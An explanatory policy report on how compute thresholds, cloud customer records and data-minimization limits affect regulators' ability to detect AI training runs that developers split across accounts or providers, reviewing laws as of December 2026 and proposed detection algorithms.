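# Data minimization and the detection of split AI training runs in compute oversight

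## Compute thresholds, cloud customer records and data minimization

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an AI training run triggers legal duties for its developer, such as notifying a government or publishing a safety plan. The laws that now use such thresholds rely on developers to count their own computation. Several proposals would add a second count by the compute provider, the firm that rents out the machines, so that a regulator could compare the two. But providers count by customer account, and one training run can span several accounts or providers. A regulator can add up the pieces only if records of them exist and someone can tell that they belong to the same run. Privacy law and commercial confidentiality are both reasons to keep few records.

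### Training compute as a trigger

People in the field use "compute" to mean either the hardware or the work it does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the second sense to the distance a car has traveled, rather than its speed. This work is measured in operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the number of operations used to make a model.

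A developer can work out this number from the design. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, give the usual approximation for transformers, the architecture of current language models: learning from one piece of text takes about six operations for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside the model. With N parameters and D tokens (words or fragments of words) the total is

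C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

A compute provider knows how many chips a customer rented, how fast they can run and how long the customer had them, but it doesn't see N or D. Multiplying the three known figures gives an upper limit on the compute any single job could have used. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, call this sort of estimate compute accounting. The limit applies to one customer at one provider, so a run split across several customer accounts or providers can exceed it.

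Regulators like compute thresholds because they can estimate a training run's compute before it starts and check it afterwards. Frontier runs cost many millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that compute is detectable and excludable as well as quantifiable, meaning that an authority can notice large installations and deny people access to them, and that few companies make the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts these properties but objects that the policies built on them assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

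Training compute is a rough measure of danger. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whose arithmetic skills appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 operations. It also cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, and a fixed threshold would miss it. A single total can also understate what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that training OpenAI's o1 to reason step by step gave it large gains over GPT-4o, for what was probably less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds*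 concludes that a threshold should be used as a filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, with a procedure for updating it.

Laws also differ in which compute they count. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad range of data. The EU AI Act uses a cumulative count that includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation done for the model before its release. California's SB 53 also adds later fine-tuning to the original run. Under a cumulative count, a developer that splits a run owes the same report regardless of whose machines or how many accounts it used, but splitting makes it less likely that anyone will notice if the report is missing.

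### Who owes what in December 2026

None of the American and European rules at the center of this debate currently requires compute providers to report customers to a government based on how much training compute they use. The duties in force at thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations fall on developers. The closest thing to such a requirement for providers is a November 2026 US export-control rule, which applies based on who owns the customer and how much computing capacity the customer can access.

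| Rule | Trigger | Who bears the duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 operations | Developers; cloud providers with foreign customers, through Commerce Department rules | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal on cloud customers (January 2024) | Foreign customers; a report when one trains a highly capable model | US cloud providers | Apparently never final |
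| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, cumulative | Developers of general-purpose models | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | No compute threshold | Whoever Commerce chose to regulate | Passed the House; not law |
| Commerce rule on remote access (November 2026) | Computing capacity open to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries | Chip exporters and data-center operators abroad | In force |

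In the EU AI Act, "provider" means the company that puts a model on the market, so the developer, not the cloud company, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations. In California, SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest of them to publish a safety framework. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 has no such requirement.

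Executive Order 14110 came closest to imposing a reporting duty on cloud providers. According to Heim and colleagues, it directed the Commerce Department to develop a customer identification program for foreign customers, which amounts to know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and a requirement to tell the government whenever a foreign customer trained a highly capable model. Commerce published its proposal in January 2024, and the order was revoked a year later. The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. In May 2026, Tan wrote in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that the cloud was still a largely unregulated channel and that Chinese firms could legally rent advanced chips even in data centers inside the United States.

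Congress has tried to give Commerce clearer powers. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of controlled items over a network. It contains no compute threshold and no duty to report customers; either would have to come from later regulations. The bill had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, from early December, named three other chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, and this one was not among them. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

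The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued an interim final rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Under the rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center abroad needs a license if they know that the center gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). The rule covers companies that are based in China, Macau or certain other countries, or whose parent company is based there. A data-center operator that later begins providing such access also needs a license, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

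TPP measures speed, so it must be converted before it can be compared with a training threshold, which counts total operations. TPP is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Hardware running continuously at that speed would take a little over four years to reach 10^26 operations and about five months to reach 10^25. The rule therefore covers much smaller users than the developer laws do, but only those with the listed nationalities.

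The BIS rule is relevant to split runs because it adds up capacity across "linked data centers", separate sites that share resources and workloads. A binding rule therefore already treats divided computing as one quantity. The rule also relies on customer records. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data center's customers come from the listed countries, and that an unresolved refusal to answer counts as presumptive knowledge of a prohibited use. The supplier keeps the answers. The rule requires monthly reports to BIS in some cases, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that these cover sales and transfers of chips to five named countries, not the renting of compute. An operator that applies for a license presumably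 has to identify the customer it wants to serve, but this is much narrower than a general report on large customers. The rule also appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computational capacity, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new statutory power.

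A narrower duty dates from January 2026, when BIS began to consider licenses for some chip sales to China under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under one condition in the Federal Register text, the buyer must run rigorous KYC checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a secondary summary, adds that exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote users. If so, the government does receive some customer names, but from exporters as part of a license application.

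### What a compute provider already holds

Most of the argument about split runs therefore concerns designs that no government has adopted. The usual starting point is a proposal by Heim and colleagues that providers keep records on foreign and domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale, and check what those customers declare. The scheme would include companies that run their own data centers, since otherwise a developer could escape it by classing its use as internal.

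Their paper sorts the information a provider could use into five kinds. Here, a node is a single computer, often with several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.

| Kind of data | Examples | Does the provider already hold it? | How easily can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Easily, for much of it |
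| Billing data | Hardware rented, hours of use | Yes | With great difficulty or not at all |
| Cluster-level data | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by altering the job, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node-level data | Chip utilization, memory traffic | Some providers do | Partly, by altering the job, probably at a cost in performance |
| The customer's code and data | Programs, training data, training settings | No, by design | Heim and colleagues give no rating |

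The evidence for these entries is modest. Heim and colleagues relied on published privacy policies and conversations with providers, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. That is probably enough to support the billing entry, since cloud companies need to meter their machines to bill customers for using them. It is weaker support for any claim about how many providers now keep node-level measurements. Heim and colleagues also caution that these measurements could expose details of a customer's data, even though they contain none of the customer's files.

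Of the records in the table, the provider's most reliable is of how much computing an account used, and its least reliable is of who controls the account. This weakness hardly matters when a developer uses one account. If a run is split across several, the overseer has to establish that the accounts share an owner, or that the jobs share a purpose, before adding up their usage, and accurate billing figures do not establish either. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, in which a firm investigates the beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately controls a customer. They think such measures may be necessary against a well-resourced actor that is hiding its identity, and practical because so few customers rent computing at this scale.

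### Data minimization and its four levers

The legal principle of data minimization comes from Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The regulation covers information about identifiable people, such as an account holder's name and IP address. It generally does not cover the power draw of a company's cluster, which is protected by contract and commercial secrecy. Proposals for compute oversight apply the principle to both kinds of information.

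People who accept data minimization can still disagree about which records are necessary, because that depends on the stated purpose. To check that a known customer has reported a known run, a regulator may need only the customer's identity and a compute total. Finding runs that someone has divided among several customers may justify records that would be excessive for the simpler check.

A scheme can minimize data in four ways, each of which can be adjusted separately. One is to limit which of the five kinds of data providers collect. Heim and colleagues exclude the customer's code and data, and say the other kinds can already reveal the type and size of a large job.

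Policymakers can also choose which customers the records cover. The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, while Heim and colleagues would add domestic ones at frontier scale. Another choice is the recording threshold, the amount of computation above which a provider must keep a record, whether or not it reports anything. This threshold can be lower than the reporting threshold, but providers would then keep records on more customers who are training nothing of interest.

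How records are shared matters separately, because a record can exist without reaching anyone who could use it. Providers might hold everything until a regulator asks for it, which is roughly what Heim and colleagues propose for the more detailed information. They might instead report routinely or compare entries with one another. Seferis and Fist assume that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of legal names.

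The remaining factor is how long providers keep the records. The GDPR treats this separately from data minimization, as "storage limitation" in Article 5(1)(e), but in compute oversight it has the same effect as the other factors. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will want to finish training within about 18 months. If providers delete their records sooner than that, the records of the early part of a slow run may be gone before the last part begins.

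### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means dividing or altering a computing job to avoid a compute-based rule. The name comes from banking, where "structuring" means breaking a large transaction into smaller ones so that none triggers the bank's automatic report to the regulator.

Seferis and Fist distinguish three kinds of structuring. In sequential structuring, a developer trains the model in a series of jobs, each below the reporting threshold and each continuing from the partly trained model produced by the previous job. In parallel structuring, which they call "disaggregated", several accounts or providers work on the same model at the same time and exchange updates at intervals. In masked structuring, the developer disguises training as other work, such as serving a finished model to users or running a scientific simulation. They argue that providers could probably detect all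 three, given certain assumptions about what the providers record and share.

Limits on retention, sharing and technical detail affect these categories differently. Sequential jobs leave traces months apart, so a short retention period does the most to hide them. A parallel run leaves simultaneous traces, but different companies may hold them, so limits on sharing matter more. A masked run can look like something else even when one provider has complete records of it under the customer's real name. Longer retention and wider sharing would do little to reveal it; the overseer would need technical data detailed enough to show what the chips were doing. A developer can also combine the categories, for example by placing the successive jobs of a sequential run with different providers.

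## The view that minimal collection hides split training runs

Under a minimal scheme, providers would keep oversight records only on customers who cross the reporting threshold, so a developer could avoid every record by keeping each part of a run below it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed KYC checks for customers above a compute threshold and warned that developers might break up large projects to escape them. Later that year, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, recommended that the Commerce Department also monitor "patterns and trends in below-threshold compute use". Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, judged that new training methods had made parallel structuring "significantly more feasible than before".

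Janet Egan is an author of all four works and Lennart Heim of three, so the works are closer to one line of research than to four independent findings. None of the works proposes that providers read customers' code or data. They criticize schemes that cover too few customers and limit each provider to its own records.

### Why a split run can leave no record

Suppose a run needs C operations in total, and providers record only customers who use at least T. A developer who divides the run into n equal parts uses C/n operations in each, and no part reaches the threshold once

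n > C / T

If the threshold is 10^26 operations, splitting a run of 2 × 10^26 into only three equal parts keeps each part below it. The scheme then has no record of any part. Better analysis can't fix this later, because software that matches customers or recognizes training needs records.

Providers would still have their billing records, but an investigator needs a reason to ask for them. In Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider gets warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold and must finish its identity checks by the time the customer reaches 100%. A customer who stays well below the threshold has given only the details needed to open an account. If a regulator becomes suspicious two years later, the provider may still know how much computing the account used, but the company behind it may have dissolved.

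The value of C also depends on what counts as one run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticizes earlier advice that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches. Developers could use such exclusions to keep large parts of their work out of the total without moving anything to another account. A provider that adds up everything an account uses will instead overcount the training, because Egan and Heim estimate that a whole development project may use two to four times the compute of the training itself. This helps the overseer, since a developer who also runs its experiments on rented machines has more computing to hide.

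Providers can partly counter sequential structuring without collecting new data. Heim and colleagues recommend that they estimate the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days requires averaging about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. A customer who computes at that speed for 30 days and then leaves has used only a third of the threshold, but the speed alone shows that the customer had enough hardware for a reportable run. Speed is less useful against parallel structuring, where each part runs at a fraction of the full rate.

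### Several accounts at one provider

Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for noticing when one entity poses as several customers. They think providers probably do this already, to stop people from getting around their terms of service, but they give no figures on how well it works. Such fraud checks presumably look for stolen cards and unpaid bills, so a developer that pays large invoices on time would give a fraud team little reason to look further.

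The size of the purchases gives some protection against split runs. In late 2023 Heim and Egan estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days and cost at least $350 million on rented hardware. A tenth of that run would still cost at least $35 million. Egan and Heim say that orders worth tens of millions usually involve negotiations with a sales team, so someone at the provider would have met the customer or its representatives.

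They also expect nearly all customers to fall far below the threshold and a few far above it, so anyone just below it would stand out. But this prediction assumes customers have no reason to avoid the threshold. Banking suggests that behavior changes once a rule is enforced. US banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. According to Egan and Heim, reporting then rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers.

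A developer could also put a different company behind each account. Egan and Heim therefore propose that providers ask for a customer's directors, senior managers and beneficial owners. They use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25% of it. They hoped that a Treasury rule due in January 2024, which required companies to disclose their beneficial owners, would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the rule. Providers can still ask customers for this information, but they have less to check it against. Heim and colleagues say that reliably linking cloud accounts to real people still needs work, and that AI tools may make it easier to forge convincing identity papers.

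Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could investigate some customers directly, because so few buy computing on this scale. This seems practical for customers near the threshold, but it would be much harder if the team had to start from every account that might be handling one tenth of a larger training run.

### Several regions of one provider

Heim and colleagues call it "relatively straightforward" to detect a run spread over one provider's data centers, because the provider can see its own infrastructure and its customers' usage in one place. They report no test of this judgment about how cloud companies work. It is plausible when a customer uses the same identity everywhere, because the provider already adds up the customer's hours for billing and can measure traffic at both ends of a connection between two of its sites.

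Using several sites is not suspicious in itself. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data center, and they expect the practice to spread because few places can supply enough electricity for the largest runs. An overseer therefore needs to know a run's total compute across sites, since alerts for jobs that cross regional boundaries would mostly flag ordinary work.

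The claim is weaker when the regions belong to different companies. Heim and colleagues use "provider" to mean the legal entity that owns and operates the data centers, so a cloud brand that works through separate national companies or local partners may count as several providers. Regulation could also encourage such arrangements. Heim and Egan warned that if the United States acted alone, its cloud companies might move their overseas data centers into foreign entities outside American rules.

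Developers already rent from companies outside the large American clouds. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. Nothing in the account suggests INF Tech split a run to avoid a threshold, but an American provider with a consolidated view of its own sites would not see a data center that another company runs.

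Privacy and data-localization laws also make split training runs harder to detect, mainly by restricting the records that link accounts. Data-localization rules require companies to keep certain data inside a country. The GDPR has no such general requirement, but it restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, and the EU's highest court has struck down two successive agreements that allowed transfers to the United States. These limits generally don't apply to a company's chip-hours, so a provider could total those worldwide. But the provider would also need the names, birth dates and nationalities of beneficial owners, which are personal data, to discover that a customer in Ireland and a customer in Singapore have the same owner.

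American authorities have some reach abroad under the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after US investigators had trouble obtaining data that American providers stored in other countries. The act helps an investigator who already knows which customer to ask about, but it doesn't oblige a provider to compile worldwide totals. To avoid conflict with allies, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report each customer to the government of the country where the customer is based. If a developer used a local company in each region, reports on the pieces of its run would go to different governments. Heim and colleagues propose making the arrangement conditional on some exchange of information, which would be essential for detecting split runs.

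### Several providers

When a developer divides a run among unrelated providers, no provider sees the whole run. Heim and colleagues say that providers would face "significant challenges" in combining their data. Competing providers don't normally tell each other who their customers are, and the same developer may appear under a different name at each one.

Parallel structuring was technically harder a few years ago. In data parallelism, a common training method, several copies of a model train on different parts of the data and then combine what they learn. Developers used to need very fast connections for this, usually within one building. Low-communication training lets the copies combine their updates much less often, by as much as a factor of 500 according to Kryś and colleagues, so groups of chips in different places can work together over ordinary internet connections.

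The copies still have to exchange data, and Kryś and colleagues think a provider might detect parallel structuring from the volume of data leaving a cluster and the addresses it goes to. But each provider sees only its own side of the exchange, and large transfers to an outside address have many innocent explanations. They conclude that detection "will be challenging without information sharing" and add that a developer could probably disguise the pattern. They also think work on KYC and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to keep up. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic about detection, but their method also depends on providers sharing what they record.

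Linking accounts by owner fails if the accounts belong to different people. Kryś and colleagues call training "decentralised" when many contributors supply computing and no central body is in charge, and reserve "distributed" for training that one organization coordinates across several sites. A decentralized project may have no single customer, so an overseer would have to recognize that the jobs belong together. By 2025, start-ups including Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. These projects were far below any legal threshold. By the usual formula, a model of that size would need more than 160 trillion tokens of text to reach even 10^25 operations. The models also performed worse than conventionally trained models of similar size, although the developers were mainly trying to show that the method worked.

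### Sharing records and watching smaller customers

Egan and Heim propose an information-sharing mechanism through which providers could identify a developer that buys computing from several of them. The main legal obstacle they discuss is antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other. They take some comfort from a statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cybersecurity threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The comparison is imperfect because warnings about hackers reveal little about a company's sales, whereas competitors could use lists of large customers and their purchases to divide a market. Egan and Heim seem aware of this, since they ask the two agencies to publish guidance and mention that Congress could protect the scheme by statute. They also suggest cryptographic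 matching, which would let providers compare customers without exchanging their full lists.

If providers recorded only customers above the threshold, they would have nothing to share about a run split into parts below it. To address this, Heim and Egan's comment to the Commerce Department proposes that American cloud companies tell the department every six months how much computing they have contracted to each geographic region. It also proposes that providers share information on individual customers approaching the threshold, so that each can learn whether such a customer is buying significant amounts elsewhere.

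The regional totals would be cheap to produce and would contain no customer names. Because the information would go only from companies to the government, Heim and Egan expect fewer antitrust problems. But a total can't show which accounts belong together. If use by Chinese companies rose sharply, the increase could come from split runs or, as Heim and Egan note, from companies sending small jobs abroad to free their domestic chips for training. Commerce would know to examine the region more closely but would need other records to do so.

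Sharing data on customers near the threshold is more direct, since it concerns identifiable firms, but it works only if at least one part of the run is large enough to count as near. In effect, this adds a second, lower threshold. A developer can stay under that one too by splitting the run into more, smaller parts, though doing so raises its costs.

A provider that monitors only operation counts may also overlook a training job whose total looks unremarkable, because a count shows how much computing a customer did but little about its purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic analysis in which RAND, a US research organization, identified an additional signal of AI work, the ratio of multiply-accumulate operations to all the instructions a chip carries out. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and neural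 networks consist largely of such steps. A high ratio could draw attention to a customer whose total is too low to trigger a report. It would not show that two customers are working on the same model, and it may not distinguish training a model from running a finished one, since both involve many of the same operations.

*Hardware-Level Governance* reports that the RAND analysis also separates KYC from compute thresholds, treating KYC as dependent on access to data that reveals a user's identity and intent, not on the amount of computing. This suggests a design that Egan and Heim mention only briefly, in which providers make light identity checks on all customers and thoroughly investigate only those above the threshold. Such a scheme would record at least a name for each part of a split run, but it would also collect information about many people whose training is of no interest to regulators.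 Heim and colleagues report that when Commerce proposed in 2024 that American cloud companies verify all their foreign customers, critics objected on grounds of privacy and competitiveness and doubted that the checks would do much against cyberattacks.

### How many providers an evader would need

Splitting a run has costs of its own, and Heim and colleagues think these may be enough to deter it. They say that regulators should compare the cost of evading a rule with the cost of obeying it and the penalty for being caught. In symbols, a developer who cares only about cost will split a run if

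S + p × F < R

where S is the extra cost of splitting, p the chance of detection, F the penalty and R the cost of reporting and complying. If split runs leave no records, p is close to zero unless an employee reports the developer. A larger penalty then makes little difference, and deterrence depends almost entirely on S.

They argue that S is high because each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above the largest current models, the next generation will exceed it about tenfold, and a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part below it. Few companies can supply that much compute, and dealing with all of them without attracting attention would be even harder. If training compute kept growing while the threshold stayed the same, the developer would need more than a hundred providers a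 generation later.

The arithmetic is correct, and in 2026 it still applies to a developer who wants a model far above the threshold and relies mainly on a larger training run to get there. It gives little protection against a developer who wants to go slightly above. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations needs only two providers to keep each part below the threshold, and its developer would owe the same report as one using 10^27. The reply also depends on each part going to a different provider, which is guaranteed only if each provider recognizes all of a customer's accounts. Otherwise, one provider may unknowingly host several parts.

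The assumption of a tenfold step in training compute has become less dependable. A developer may be able to get large gains from additional training that uses much less compute than the original run. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which is called inference scaling and adds nothing to the training total. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether cloud providers could monitor dangerous uses of inference scaling and finds major hurdles. One is that heavy use of a finished model may not look unusual enough for a provider to notice. A developer relying on these gains might need less than ten times the training compute, and therefore fewer than ten providers.

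The supply of computing has changed too. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A B200 performs a little over twice as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. If Tencent used the chips as efficiently as Heim and Egan assumed in their 2023 estimate, the contract would provide 10^26 operations in about three months. The deal shows that an overseer can't count only the largest American clouds, though it doesn't show that more than ten such companies have chips to spare.

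Low-communication training directly reduces S because it removes much of the performance penalty that Heim and colleagues relied on in 2024. But Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely developers are to attempt parallel structuring. They expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead in advanced AI because these methods change how developers arrange their chips, not how many they need.

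## The view that a few technical records are enough

A developer who splits a training run still needs about as much computing, and compute providers bill for all of it. Seferis and Fist therefore argue that providers could find split runs from records of what hardware each customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves between the machines, without seeing anyone's code or training data. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026, and they presented an earlier version at ICML, another AI conference, in 2025. The training experiments they discuss date from 2023 and 2024.

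### Five assumptions about providers and developers

| Label | Assumption | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training | A small group of companies can exchange records |
| A2 | Providers can measure each job without reading the customer's code or data | Both detection algorithms |
| A3 | Providers can carry out KYC checks | Assigning each job to a customer |
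| A4 | Providers may report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body | Adding up jobs at different providers |
| A5 | A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months | The limit on computing speed |

Seferis and Fist take A2 from Heim and colleagues. Tim Fist co-wrote both papers, so the later paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. Seferis and Fist's algorithms need less data than A2 allows. They use the hardware a customer rents, the hours of use, the speed of the connections between nodes and the volume of data that jobs exchange, but not node-level data such as chip utilization.

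A3 and A4 are further from current practice. Seferis and Fist write that cloud providers already have to verify their customers' identities, but the American proposal to require this for foreign customers apparently never became a final rule. They describe A4 as partly implemented and consider the remaining obstacle political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They think providers might start exchanging records voluntarily. The reports would carry identifiers instead of names, so a central body could add up a customer's jobs before learning who the customer is.

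A5 sets the standard of success. A typical frontier run takes about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist allow for one that takes 18 months. If detection forces a secret run to take three years or more, they call the result "effectively safe", because the leading models will have advanced and governments will have had time to react. They don't claim that detection could stop a patient developer from ever finishing. This standard is sensible for a developer in a commercial race, but it is less reassuring where the danger lies in a particular ability, since a model that could help someone make a weapon could still do so after other models overtake it.

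### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 classifies jobs one at a time. The provider asks the customer what a job is for, and if the customer declares it as training, the algorithm classifies it as "training". For any other job, the provider compares three figures with fixed limits: the total number of operations (limit C), the number of operations per second (limit R) and the speed of the connections between nodes (limit B). A job that reaches all three limits is classified as "training", one that reaches one or two as "potentially training", and one that reaches none as "non-training".

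Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit C at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold, so that the algorithm also catches jobs that form a small part of a larger run. They would set the limit B near the speed of the connectors in current AI clusters. A job needs to reach only one limit, so the algorithm, taken literally, would flag almost any job on a modern AI cluster, however small. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms at this stage because they consider a missed training run much worse than an unnecessary inspection.

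Algorithm 2 decides which customers to inspect. It starts with one customer's identifier and the jobs that Algorithm 1 has flagged. It then looks at every possible time interval and makes three checks:

- It adds up jobs that follow one another and divides the total by their combined duration. The customer goes to inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold or the rate reaches R.
- It adds up jobs that run at the same time, if they exchange more than a set amount of data, D, and applies the same two limits.
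- It repeats the calculation for combinations of sequential and parallel jobs.

The limit C is the low figure of 10^24 in Algorithm 1 and whatever threshold the law sets in Algorithm 2. R is the same in both because splitting a job into consecutive parts doesn't slow it down.

The paper's Algorithm 2 takes as input only jobs that are running now or that the customer has booked for later. By the time the last part of a sequential run begins, the earlier parts have finished and would no longer be on the list. The overseer would therefore also need records of finished jobs, going back at least the 18 months that A5 allows.

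### Why disguise cannot reduce the count

Masked structuring seems the hardest kind to catch, but Seferis and Fist reply that disguise is always additive. A developer can pile extra activity on top of a training job, but the job still has to do the computing that training requires. If a run needs W operations within a time t, then whatever else the machines do,

observed operations ≥ W

observed average rate ≥ W / t

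The strongest part of the argument is its use of a job's theoretical operations in Algorithm 1. A provider calculates this upper limit from its billing data through compute accounting, so a customer can't lower the figure by using the chips inefficiently.

The argument is weaker for connection speed, because the speed needed depends on the training method. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe training a model with 8.6 billion parameters on volunteers' machines over ordinary internet connections. But a job that stays below B is still flagged if it reaches C or R, which helps Seferis and Fist's case.

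The overseer would also have to lower the limits as algorithms improve. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year, and at that pace the rate limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level in two years. They recommend that experts review the limits regularly.

Additivity prevents missed runs but doesn't reduce false alarms. A company that serves a popular model to millions of users may do as much computing as one that trains a new model, and both would go to inspection. Usage data might tell them apart, but Seferis and Fist say the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training.

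They also say little about what an inspector would do. To check whether a job really is a simulation, a regulator needs more than the job's size and speed. It could ask the customer for evidence, or it could use hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what it ran without revealing the code or data. According to Seferis and Fist, the technology for this exists but would take two to four years to build into AI chips and servers. A few records may therefore be enough to choose which customers to inspect, but each inspection requires much more information about the customer. This still fits data minimization, as long as few customers are inspected at a time.

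### A run divided among three providers

Suppose one customer runs three consecutive jobs, each at a different provider. Each job lasts 100 days and uses 4 × 10^25 operations, well below a threshold of 10^26. If the providers report the jobs under one identifier, Algorithm 2 adds them up:

3 × 4 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26

The total crosses the threshold on day 250, when the run is five-sixths complete. If the providers report jobs at booking, the overseer can see the problem as soon as the customer books the third job.

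The rate test is faster and needs no other provider's records. The limit R follows from A5. If 10^26 operations must take at least three years, the fastest acceptable rate is

10^26 / (3 × 365 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

Each of the three jobs runs at

4 × 10^25 / (100 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 4.6 × 10^18 operations per second

This rate is more than four times the limit, so each provider could flag its own job on the first day. The result holds for any number of consecutive jobs, because completing 10^26 operations in 18 months requires an average of about 2.1 × 10^18 per second, twice the limit, and cutting the work into shorter jobs doesn't change that average.

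Parallel jobs can each stay below the limit, so the overseer has to add them together. Linking records across providers therefore matters mainly for these slower jobs, and much less for a fast run that a developer has split into consecutive jobs.

The rate test would also flag many customers who are doing nothing wrong. At the efficiency that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, a few thousand Nvidia H100 chips are enough to reach the limit, or fewer if the provider counts theoretical speed. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s, enough for thousands of clusters of that size. Seferis and Fist assume that unnecessary inspections will impose little burden because only a handful of companies can afford frontier training. But their limit is well below the frontier, so this assumption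 looks optimistic.

A lawful run by an open research project can come close to triggering an inspection under Algorithm 1. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run that would take about 90 days and finish pretraining on 1 December. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this takes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, which passes the 10^24 limit in Algorithm 1, at an average of 3.2 × 10^17 per second, well below R. But Algorithm 1 counts the operations the hardware could do at full speed. If the chips reach 30% of their theoretical speed, as Epoch AI assumes for a frontier data center, the rate in Algorithm 1 is almost exactly R. Whether an inspector visits Marin would then depend on how the provider counts operations, so a regulator would need to specify the counting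 method along with the limit.

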